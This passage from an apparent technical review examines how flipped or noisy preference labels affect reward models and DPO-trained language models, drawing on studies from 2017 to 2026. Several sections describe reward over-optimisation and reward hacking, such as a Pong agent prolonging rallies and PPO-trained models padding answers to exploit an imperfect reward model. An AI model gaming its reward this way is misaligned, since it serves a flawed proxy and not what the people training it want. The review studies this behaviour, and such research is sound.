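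The benefit depends on errors being more common on close pairs than on clear ones. Random flips are equally common on both, and they hide the information that natural disagreement would provide. A pair that raters decide 68 to 32 might have a true margin of 0.76 and no flips, or a margin of 3 and 30% flips. A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the formula, which is the idea behind some of the corrected loss functions. Even then, large margins are hard to recover. Margins of 3 and 5 correspond to preferences of 95.3% and 99.3% with clean labels, but 68.1% and 69.7% with 30% flips, and telling the latter two apart takes a great many labels.

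The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels for 300,000 comparisons from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory also predicts this trend under noise, but only with more comparisons. These errors fall mostly on close pairs, where a wrong choice matters little, so the result doesn't show that a reward model would perform as well if 33.6% of labels were flipped uniformly at random.

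### A guarantee for DPO and similar methods

Angluin and Laird's proof applies to choosing a rule from a list. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a comparable result for training language models directly on flipped preference pairs. The result covers DPO and two related methods: IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss.

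Im and Li study a simple setting with two kinds of prompt and two possible responses, y₊ and y₋, each a single word or symbol. The correct preference is y₊ for the first kind of prompt and y₋ for the second. The language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of d numbers, which they treat as a point on a sphere. The two kinds of prompt form two clouds on the sphere, each scattered around its own central direction, and a parameter γ measures how tight the clouds are. Each of the N training labels is flipped independently with probability ε, and training stops early, before the boundary between the two answers has turned far from its initial direction.

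If the central directions are far enough apart, and if

ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2+γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

then with high probability the share of new examples on which the model prefers the wrong answer is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2+γ)))

where C and c don't depend on the flip rate. The second formula doesn't contain ε at all. Up to the limit in the first formula, flips leave the guarantee untouched. Rearranging the first formula shows that the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/(γ²(1−2ε)²). The squared cost of 1988 thus reappears, joined by a second factor that makes loosely clustered data more expensive.

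Both factors come from averaging. At the start of training, the update depends on the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Flips move some points into the wrong group, which multiplies the expected difference by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Widely spread embeddings and small samples add random error. This is the two-class form of the cancellation argument for image classifiers. Like that argument, it does not cover memorisation, because Im and Li stop training before memorisation can occur.

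As the flip rate approaches 50%, the expected error rises almost linearly towards one half. Im and Li derive this from a symmetry between flip rates of ε and 1 − ε. Reversing every label in a dataset produces a model with exactly opposite predictions, so the expected errors at the two rates must add up to one.

The theorem gives no useful numerical guarantee for current datasets. Its formal version requires cos φ to be less than γ/(5(γ+2)), where φ is half the angle between the central directions. That bound is always below 0.2, so the directions must be more than 156° apart, which is almost opposite. The theorem also requires tan φ to be at most √(log N), which at such angles means more than 26 billion examples. Im and Li's own measurements suggest much smaller angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the embeddings had an average length of about 140, and the centres of the two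 groups were 5 units apart on one task and 18 on another. If both measurements use the same scale, the angles are roughly 2° and 8°. The theorem is better evidence for how the harm from flipped labels depends on their frequency and the separation between groups than for any particular tolerable rate of flips.

To test that dependence, Im and Li first trained linear models on artificial points in 512 dimensions, varying how tightly the points clustered and how many there were. As predicted, the models stayed accurate at higher flip rates with tighter clusters or more points.

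They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements from Anthropic's collection of model evaluations, flipping between 0 and 50% of the training labels. One set concerns a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals with agents one can't communicate with). Accuracy began its steady decline at a higher flip rate on the second set, which has the larger separation between its two groups of statements. The pattern was similar for all three loss functions.

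Separation depends on the model as well as the data. The table gives the distance between the two groups' average embeddings in the three models that Im and Li compared.

| Model | Removing safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

On both tasks, the instruction-tuned model was the most robust to flipped labels and the 3-billion-parameter model the least, which matches the order of their separations. Increasing separation beyond a certain point helped little. Im and Li suggest that developers measure separation before training and use a noise-robust loss if the separation is low. The evidence fits that advice but is limited, because there were only two tasks and the models also differ in size and prior training. Both tasks are closer to sorting statements into two classes than to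 judging which of two long replies is better.

Im and Li add that if flip rates vary between examples, the theorem should still hold with the average rate in place of ε. Angluin and Laird's example with two kinds of case shows that this isn't always true. The claim is reasonable when the variation is unrelated to the examples' content, and wrong when one kind of example has a flip rate above 50%.

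### Flips added to existing flips

Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, because by the estimates they cite, 25 to 30% of its labels are already wrong. When researchers flip labels in such a dataset, the resulting error rate is lower than the sum of the original error rate and the flip rate, because flipping a wrong label corrects it.

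Suppose 25% of the labels are wrong and a researcher flips 30% of all labels at random. Of the 75% that were correct, 30% become wrong, which is 22.5% of the dataset. Of the 25% that were wrong, 70% stay wrong, which is 17.5%. The total is 40%. In general, the factors of 1 − 2ε multiply:

1 − 2ε_total = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂)

Here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which again gives 40%. If an experiment reports good results at "30% flips" on such a dataset, the model has therefore tolerated about 40% wrong labels, which is more impressive. By the squared rule, though, the original labels already require four times as many pairs as clean ones would, so the unflipped baseline was well below what clean labels could achieve. The calculation assumes that the existing errors are as random as the added ones. If raters make the same mistakes, those mistakes don't average out, and the formula no longer describes their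 effect.

Noise in the test labels affects measured accuracy in the same way. If a reward model ranks a share p of pairs correctly and a share ε of the test labels is flipped, its measured pairwise accuracy is ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With 25% of the test labels flipped, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and one that ranks 90% of pairs correctly scores 70%.

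## Reward models trained on flipped preferences, 2024 to 2026

Experiments that deliberately flip preference labels start from datasets that already contain errors, and estimates of the original error rate vary widely. Results vary less across the experiments themselves, where reward models usually lose little pairwise accuracy until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped. But pairwise accuracy understates the damage, because guessing already scores 50% and the test labels also contain errors.

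### How many preference labels are wrong

Researchers usually estimate the error rate by comparing two sets of judgements on the same response pairs. Gao and colleagues collected published rates for several datasets, Shen and colleagues quote two more, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives two for HH-RLHF.

| Dataset | Judgements compared | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (multi-turn questions) | Crowd workers and a ground truth | 19–37% |
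| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | Human raters and the collected labels | 24% |
| OpenAI's instruction-following data | One annotator and another | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and annotators | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | 50 online participants and the existing labels | 44% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by website users) | AI judges and human preferences | 22–36% |
| WebGPT (answers to questions) | A reward model and human preferences | 35% |

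A disagreement rate is not an error rate. When two raters disagree about a pair, the mistaken one may not be the one whose label is in the dataset. If both have the same error rate e and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability A = (1 − e)² + e², which rearranges to

(1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1

By this formula, 76% agreement on summaries implies an error rate of about 14% for each rater, and 73% agreement on instructions implies 16%. The 63% agreement on HH-RLHF implies an error rate of about 25%, close to the 25 to 30% that Im and Li cite. Wu infers only 10 to 15% from the same agreement rate. If errors are independent, Wu's estimate would mean the researchers were wrong on about a third of the pairs, which seems unlikely.

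The formula also assumes that every pair has one correct answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two raters with identical tastes will sometimes disagree on close pairs. If each prefers "blue" to "green" 82% of the time, they agree only 70% of the time, even though neither has misread anything. When raters want different things from a response, conflicting labels can each be right for the rater who gave them.

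High agreement can also hide errors if both sets of judgements share them. UltraFeedback, a popular dataset with ratings from an AI judge, had a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months after release. According to Wu, the corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of all examples, and developers found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated label noise without a second rater by using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset of responses from Reddit.

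The two high figures probably overstate the errors. Pan and colleagues label each response separately, and their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are exactly twice the dataset's 160,800 training pairs. A rejected response can be good and only slightly worse than its partner, so a classifier that sees it alone has little chance of predicting its label. The three datasets with low figures contain ratings of individual responses, which are much easier to predict from a single response. A low figure still shows only that the labels are predictable, which they would also be if a rater had a consistent bias.

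### Four datasets with 30% of labels flipped

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS (Chatbot Arena votes, excluding ties) and SafeRLHF, a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF. They started from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and flipped a growing share of the training labels. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs with 30% of the training labels flipped, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

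| Dataset | OPT-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

The pattern was similar on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs for testing reward models. Scores for chat and safety did not change significantly until 40% of the labels were flipped. On harder chat questions and on reasoning, most of the models scored too low for a useful comparison. No dataset overtook one that had started ahead of it as the flip rate rose.

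Shen and colleagues explained the small losses by examining the Bradley-Terry preference probabilities implied by the reward models' scores. As the flip rate rose, these probabilities moved closer to 50% but stayed on the same side of it. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a probability falls, so it fell little.

The probabilities moved towards 50% fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS. Shen and colleagues suggested that HH-RLHF may have had more noise to begin with. Yet the models trained on LMSYS kept over 92% of their peak accuracy, so confidence can fall quickly without a large loss of accuracy.

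Calibration appeared to improve with flipped labels. For UltraFeedback, expected calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flips. This is the usual measure of calibration, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Shen and colleagues entered every test pair twice, once in each order. Otherwise, the preferred response would always come first, and only a model that was certain and right about every pair could score zero.

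The lower calibration error is a poor reason to welcome noise. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has a calibration error of zero and is useless. Calibration probably improved because the reward model was overconfident on RewardBench. Flipping 30% of the labels should keep most predicted preferences below about 70%, which removes much of the overconfidence whether or not the model has learned more about the responses.

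### Accuracy above chance

Shen and colleagues' table supports a weaker claim than their description of all four datasets as "extremely noise invariant". A reward model that has learned nothing still scores 50%, which is 71% of a peak of 70% and 77% of a peak of 65%. The lowest figure in the table, 78.9% of peak, could therefore come from a model that learned almost nothing.

A better measure is how much of the accuracy above chance survives. If the peak accuracy is P and the model keeps a share R of it, this is

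(RP − 0.5) / (P − 0.5)

The table applies the formula to the lowest, median and highest of the 16 results, for three possible peaks.

| Share of peak accuracy kept | Peak of 65% | Peak of 70% | Peak of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.9% (lowest) | 9% | 26% | 44% |
| 93.0% (median) | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| 95.4% (highest) | 80% | 84% | 88% |

In the median case, flipping 30% of the labels thus removed between a fifth and a third of what the reward model had learned. That is good robustness to so many errors, but not invariance. Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, the worst case, lost much more. Wu's results on the same dataset imply a peak accuracy of about 67% for a smaller model. If Llama2-7B peaked at a similar level, it kept less than a fifth of its accuracy above chance.

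Measuring robustness as a percentage of peak accuracy also makes difficult datasets look more robust than easy ones. A reward model whose accuracy drops to chance (50%) retains 83% of its peak if it reached 60% with the original labels, but only 56% if it reached 90%.

Errors in the test labels shrink the measured differences further. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, and flips in the training data reduce a reward model's true accuracy from 85% to 75%, its measured accuracy falls from 67.5% to 62.5%, half the true drop. The model then appears to keep 93% of its peak accuracy rather than 88%.

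Accuracy above chance doesn't have this problem. In the example, its true value falls from 35 to 25 points and its measured value from 17.5 to 12.5, so the model keeps 71% of its accuracy above chance in both cases. Random errors in the test labels multiply the values before and after the drop by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Systematic errors don't cancel, because a reward model that has learned the raters' mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them.

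### Whether flips cost more than lost data

According to the theory of random flips, flipping 30% of the labels should do about as much damage as cutting the dataset to 16% of its size. These experiments can test that prediction.

Shen and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with dataset size. On SafeRLHF, each doubling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7%, depending on the starting model. Losing 2.6 doublings should therefore lower accuracy by 6 to 12%. The measured losses were 6 to 15% when 30% of the preferences were flipped, which is a close match for a theory that ignores the details of training.

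The results on HH-RLHF fit less well. Reward models trained on only 10 to 25% of the dataset reached 95% of the accuracy they got from all of it, so flipping 30% of the labels should have lowered accuracy by about 5%. Accuracy actually fell by 7 to 21%. The flipped labels seem to have done some harm beyond the information they destroyed. The models may have memorised the wrong labels, which can't happen when they train on a smaller set of correct pairs, but the experiment didn't test this.

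Much of the reward models' tolerance to flipped labels comes from training on more preference pairs than necessary, so a model trained on only a few thousand pairs is likely to be less tolerant.

### Steady accuracy and shrinking margins

Wu measured the reward margin as well as accuracy, using all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. Wu flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the training labels and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. The reward models started from either DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, or Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. Wu trained each model for one pass through the data, using five random seeds for every DeBERTa setting and three for every Gemma setting.

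The table shows DeBERTa's fall in accuracy. The last column is calculated from Wu's figures, using the fact that accuracy had fallen to chance when 50% of preferences were flipped.

| Flip rate | Fall in accuracy | Share of accuracy above chance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

With 30% of preferences flipped, the model kept 93% of its original accuracy, the same as the median in Shen and colleagues' experiments. DPO kept a similar share on this dataset. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), DPO's implicit reward ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly with the original labels and 58.5% with 30% flipped, or 92% of the original accuracy.

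The average margin fell much faster. In Wu's fitted curves, it halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. If the margin shrank by a factor of 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, it would halve at 25%. The exact formula predicts that large margins halve at lower flip rates, about 15% for a margin of 3, so DeBERTa's early fall is unsurprising.

The late fall in Gemma's margin is harder to explain, because the formula never puts the flip rate at which the margin halves above 25%. Wu tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%, and the halving point depends on the shape of the fitted curve, so the discrepancy is smaller than it looks. Still, the curve implies that Gemma kept more than half of its margin at 30% flips, where the theory allows at most 40% of the margin to remain. The theory describes a model that has reached the lowest possible loss with unlimited data, and one pass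 through HH-RLHF may leave a model some way from that.

Many developers rescale rewards before reinforcement learning, so Wu overstates the damage in describing the halved margin as a halving of the reward signal. Random flips should produce much of the contrast between steady accuracy and falling margins. The models also became less confident without reversing their rankings. For DeBERTa, the share of test pairs ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero when half the training labels were flipped, while high-confidence mistakes did not become more common.

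Agreement with the model trained on the original labels is more informative than either measure. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by less than one point, but it ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from that model. Judged by the test labels, about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. With 30% flipped, the two models differed on 20% of pairs. Some of these differences would probably appear between any two training runs, even without flipped labels.

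A developer could detect the change by comparing the two models pair by pair. In Wu's trials, a standard statistical test detected it in 64% of comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped, and in all of them when 20% were flipped. But the test requires a model trained on clean labels, and a developer who had those labels would have little reason to train on the noisy ones.

### Reliance on length

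DeBERTa's scores correlated more strongly with response length as the flip rate rose. The Pearson correlation was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels flipped, and 0.29 with 30% flipped.

Wu reports that the correlation between reward and response length grew from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with 50% of them flipped. The first figure is an ordinary correlation, but the second is a rank correlation, which measures only whether longer responses tend to rank higher, so the two can't be compared directly. The ordinary correlation at 50% flips was 0.15, no higher than with the original labels. The rise up to 30% flips is therefore the better evidence of growing reliance on length.

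The rank correlation of 0.39 is still informative. When half of the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about whether raters like long responses, so any preference for length must come from the pretrained network or from the way it turns text into a score. Flips weaken the labels' signal about quality, so such built-in tendencies determine more of the ranking. These tendencies may also explain why the model trained on 50% flips still agreed with the clean one on 56% of pairs.

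This limits how far one can treat flips as a harmless rescaling, because shrinking every margin in the same proportion would leave the correlation with length unchanged. The problem would also be harder to see on a test set where the better response is often longer, because a model that relies on length would keep some of its accuracy there.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Wu also tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling. A small Gemma model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. For each reward model, Wu selected the highest-scoring response among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold reward model and scored the selected responses.

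The gold score rose by 0.335 when the clean reward model made the choice. The gain shrank as the flip rate increased and was effectively zero at 50%, where the picks were no better than random. Every reward model's own scores rose with N, even those of the model trained on 50% flips.

The best score would rise with more samples even if the reward model scored responses at random, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer therefore can't judge best-of-N by the same score used to select the response.

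Wu argues that the corrupted reward models cause harm at flip rates that don't show up in standard accuracy. The complete loss of the gain doesn't support this, because it occurred at 50% flips, where accuracy had fallen by 17 points to chance. At the relevant flip rates, 10 to 30%, a rough calculation suggests moderate losses. If scores follow a normal distribution, two reward models that agree on 80% of pairs have a correlation of about 0.8, and selecting with one achieves about 80% of the gain from selecting with the other. By this estimate, 30% flips would reduce the gain by about a fifth and 10% flips by about 6%.

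Another weakness of the test is that the gold reward model was also one of the models being compared. It was trained on HH-RLHF labels, of which perhaps a quarter are wrong. A model trained on flipped labels therefore loses points whenever it disagrees with the gold model, even when the gold model is wrong. Human judgements of the selected responses would measure the harm better.

### Graded labels and larger models

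Some datasets record how much better the preferred response is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their loss function uses learned boundaries between the seven levels. To test it, they replaced a share of the labels with random levels and measured accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

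Replacing labels with random levels is a form of dilution, because a random level points in the right direction as often as in the wrong one. Replacing 25% of the labels is therefore roughly equivalent to flipping 12.5%. The second column of the table gives the equivalent flip rates.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
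| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline. It does on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench accuracy fell by about four points, or 11% of the accuracy above chance. At an equivalent flip rate of 25%, the loss was a quarter of the accuracy above chance, slightly more than expected from Wu's figures.

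The smaller differences may be partly due to chance. The reasoning score on RewardBench fell from 80% to 62% with half of the labels replaced, then rose to 72% with three quarters replaced. More noise should not raise the score, so the scores evidently vary by several points for other reasons.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving labels up or down by one level. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed at 85% even when they moved every label. A one-level move can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but not into "slightly worse", so this noise never reverses a preference. The result shows that a reward model can cope with raters who misjudge the strength of a preference, but it doesn't show whether one can cope with flipped preferences.

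Random flips have since become a routine test for new training methods. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls them a standard protocol and applies them to models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model fell to random performance on RewardBench when 50% of the labels were flipped, while its own method kept some ability to rank responses. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information, so the ability can't have come from them. The paper attributes it to what the model learned before this stage of training, so the comparison at 50% shows how well a method preserves earlier knowledge.

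It isn't clear whether larger reward models tolerate more flips. Wu suggests they may, because the margin halved later for Gemma than for the much smaller DeBERTa. But the two also differ in architecture, and in Shen and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B had larger losses on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF than the two smaller models. Llama2-7B-chat, which is the same size, lost much less. On HH-RLHF, this may be because it had already been trained on part of the dataset.

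Pan and colleagues tested the largest models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each response in PKU-SafeRLHF one of two labels based on the severity of its harm, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They then trained a small network to predict the labels from a language model's embeddings, either with ordinary training or with a method that discards suspicious examples. After ordinary training, the network explained 65% of the variance in the clean test labels with embeddings from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 69% with those from the 72-billion-parameter model. Discarding suspicious examples raised these figures by about nine points, to 74% and 78%.

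A larger language model therefore didn't remove the effect of noise in this test. However, the language models' weights stayed fixed during training, so the result is weak evidence about large reward models that can adjust all their weights. Unlike pairwise accuracy, squared error also penalizes less extreme probabilities when the ranking is correct. With 20% of labels flipped, a perfectly trained network gives a clearly harmful response an 80% probability of being harmful instead of 100%, which adds 0.04 to its squared error even if it ranks every response correctly. The two methods differed by only 0.021 to 0.026 in average squared error across the six language models tested, so less extreme probabilities alone could account for the whole difference.

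## Language models optimised on flipped preferences, 2017 to 2026

A reward model trained with 30% of its labels flipped can rank most pairs correctly and still be a poor guide for training a language model. Pairwise accuracy measures performance on typical pairs, whereas reinforcement learning and best-of-N favour the responses with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be too high. Language models usually still improve when a quarter of the labels are wrong. But flips make it riskier to optimise for ever higher scores, and much of the benefit disappears between flip rates of 40% and 50%.

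### A 10% chance of a random answer

Researchers allowed for wrong preference labels early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by asking people which of two video clips, each one to two seconds long, was better. They trained a reward model on the answers and used reinforcement learning to maximise its score.

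Their reward model makes one change to the Bradley-Terry formula: it assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%. If m is the reward margin of the better clip, the chance that a person prefers it becomes

0.05 + 0.9 σ(m)

Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the comparison. Under the unmodified preference formula, the error rate falls toward zero as the difference in reward between the two options grows.

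The change mainly limits the damage from mistakes on obvious pairs. Suppose the reward model gives one clip a margin of 5 over another, but the labeller picks the other clip. With the ordinary loss, this label pulls the margin down with a strength of 0.99. When the loss includes the assumption that 10% of answers are random, the strength is only 0.11, because a labelling mistake is then a more likely explanation than a wrong margin.

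Christiano and colleagues removed several parts of their method to measure what each contributed, but they didn't do this for their assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* notes that they didn't explain how they chose 10%, and estimates the rate from data instead.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) compared human labels with synthetic ones that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. If random flips were the only difference, the human flip rate would be about 11%, because n labels flipped with probability p are about as informative as (1 − 2p)²n clean labels. This estimate is rough because contractors also labelled at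 an uneven pace. On one robot task, human labels did better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

Another of their tests showed that a reward model can produce unintended behaviour even without label noise. They fitted the reward model only to synthetic labels on clips from the start of training. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. It was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward.

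### Flips and over-optimisation

A reward model is a proxy for what people want. Over-optimisation begins at the point where a higher proxy score means worse responses.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap simulator of human feedback in which 13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts act as raters. To imitate human inconsistency, they replaced half of the training labels with random ones, giving a dilution ratio of 1 and a flip rate of 25%. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 preference pairs, with methods including best-of-N and PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

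When the labels came from people or from the noisy simulator, the win rate at first rose with the proxy score and then fell. It kept rising with labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt, so a researcher using those labels would have greatly overestimated how far one can optimise the proxy score before the win rate falls.

To find the cause of over-optimisation, Dubois and colleagues varied the raters and the label flips separately and measured the effect on best-of-N. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with N, whether the labels came from one GPT-4 prompt or from all 13 raters. Adding flips produced most of the over-optimisation. They chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tried (out of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%) at which over-optimisation appeared, so the simulator resembles human data in this respect partly by design. They found this threshold with 10,000 pairs and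 a limited range of N, and there is no reason to expect the same one in other set-ups.

In a further comparison, human judges preferred the starting model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 44% of the time. After PPO, this figure was 55% with human labels, 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 43% with labels from the noisy simulator. Flips can't explain the whole difference between the last two results, because the simulator also used 13 raters whose preferences differed from those of the single prompt. When the simulated raters judged the responses, training on the noisy labels raised the model's win rate from 37% to 47%.

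It isn't obvious why random flips would make responses worse rather than just slow their improvement. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. The expected gain in quality from choosing the highest-scoring of N responses is the gain from a perfect reward model multiplied by the correlation between proxy and quality. Flips lower the correlation, but the gain keeps growing with N. For quality to fall, the errors must be worst among the highest-scoring responses.

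Flipped preferences could plausibly contribute to over-optimisation by making reward models rely more on length. Wu found that a reward model's scores depended more on length as the flip rate rose to 30%. A slight preference for longer answers does little harm among ordinary responses, many of which are too short. It does more harm when an algorithm searches for the highest score, since padding an answer may be easier than improving it. None of these experiments tested this link directly.

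### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the set-up of Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who had found persistent over-optimisation with error-free labels. Coste and colleagues labelled 46,000 pairs of responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, flipped 25% of the labels, and trained much smaller reward models on the pairs. They used these smaller models to choose among up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or to train a 1.4-billion-parameter language model with PPO.

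With clean labels, over-optimisation was hard to observe in best-of-N, even with many responses, so the experiments used 25% flipped labels to bring it out. It was also hard to predict from ordinary test results. Among five reward models that differed only in their random seed, the one with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did.

For example, when asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, one of the PPO-trained models named the right one and then repeated, in slightly different words, that the airport was a major hub and a popular destination.

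To reduce over-optimisation, they combined the five reward models' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-N with flipped labels, the average still over-optimised, but the other two methods did not. All three raised the final gold score above that of a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

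The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale has its zero. The corresponding win rates are much closer together. With the disagreement penalty, the chosen response beat a single reward model's choice 57% of the time with clean labels and 58% with flipped labels. For PPO, the win rates were 60% and 63%.

The reward models disagreed more from the start when trained on flipped labels. During PPO, their disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the language model maximised the average score, but only by about 20% with the penalty. Maximising the average evidently led the language model towards responses that some reward models overrated.

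Coste and colleagues trained all five reward models on the same flipped labels, for five passes through the data. Disagreement among the models can therefore expose only errors that vary with the random seed, such as different ways of fitting individual flips. The models will agree on any mistake that is frequent enough for all five to learn.

PPO also needed a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, this penalty had to be so strong that it noticeably hurt performance. It only needed to be one twentieth as strong when combined with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. The results were similar with 35% of labels flipped.

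### DPO with up to half of the labels wrong

Gao and colleagues, a different group from Leo Gao's, tested noise rates up to 50%. They trained T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. They generated eight responses to each prompt with the model, grouped them into four pairs, and used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to label the better response in each pair. They then corrupted these labels, trained the model on them with DPO, and used the gold model to measure the trained model's win rate against the starting model.

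They produced wrong labels in three ways:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise draws each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, after dividing the reward difference by a temperature τ. A higher τ gives more errors, mostly on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each gold score before comparing the two.

With stochastic noise at τ = 1, which is the plain Bradley-Terry formula, slightly more than 20% of the summary labels and slightly less than 30% of the dialogue labels disagree with the gold scores. Ordinary disagreement over close pairs could therefore account for much of the 20 to 40% noise in real preference data.

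At noise rates below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the trained model beat the starting model more than half of the time.

With 50% of the labels flipped, the win rate fell below one half. Labels flipped at this rate are random and contain nothing to learn, so with unlimited data DPO would leave the model unchanged. The lower win rate suggests that the model had fitted the noise in individual labels, and that this made its responses slightly worse.

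The kind of noise made no significant difference at a given rate. This is somewhat surprising, because random flips affect clear pairs as often as close ones and should destroy more information. The experiments used one small model and two tasks, so they don't rule out a modest difference.

Gao and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage. More dropout clearly hurt. Raising β, which keeps the trained model closer to the starting one, didn't help and sometimes hurt. This would be expected from the calculation for DPO, in which flipping 30% of the labels already has the effect of multiplying β by about 2.5. Raising β further holds back a model that is already changing too little. Coste and colleagues did find a strong penalty useful, but for stopping PPO before it reached responses that the reward model overrated.

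Filtering worked better, but only for some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues used the gold scores to calculate how confident one could be about which response in each pair was better, and trained only on pairs above a threshold. An 80% threshold removed more than half of the data but consistently improved the win rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise, because the wrong labels were concentrated among the discarded pairs. It didn't help against random flips, because the remaining pairs had the same flip rate as before. A 99% threshold left too little data and made results worse in every case.

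The filter also had an advantage because it measured confidence with the same gold model that defined the correct answer. Anyone with such a model could relabel the pairs instead of filtering them. Developers don't have one, so they would have to estimate confidence from several raters or reward models, and would probably gain less from the filter.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) keeps the close pairs but gives them less weight. It requires a soft label p for each pair, the estimated probability that a rater prefers the first response, and multiplies the margin in the DPO loss by 2p − 1. A pair that raters would split 95 to 5 keeps 90% of its margin, a 55 to 45 pair keeps 10%, and an even split has no effect on training. Conservative DPO, an older and milder loss, trains the model to match p itself. For a 55 to 45 pair, its target margin is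 0.2, so it reduces the margin if the model already separates the two responses by more.

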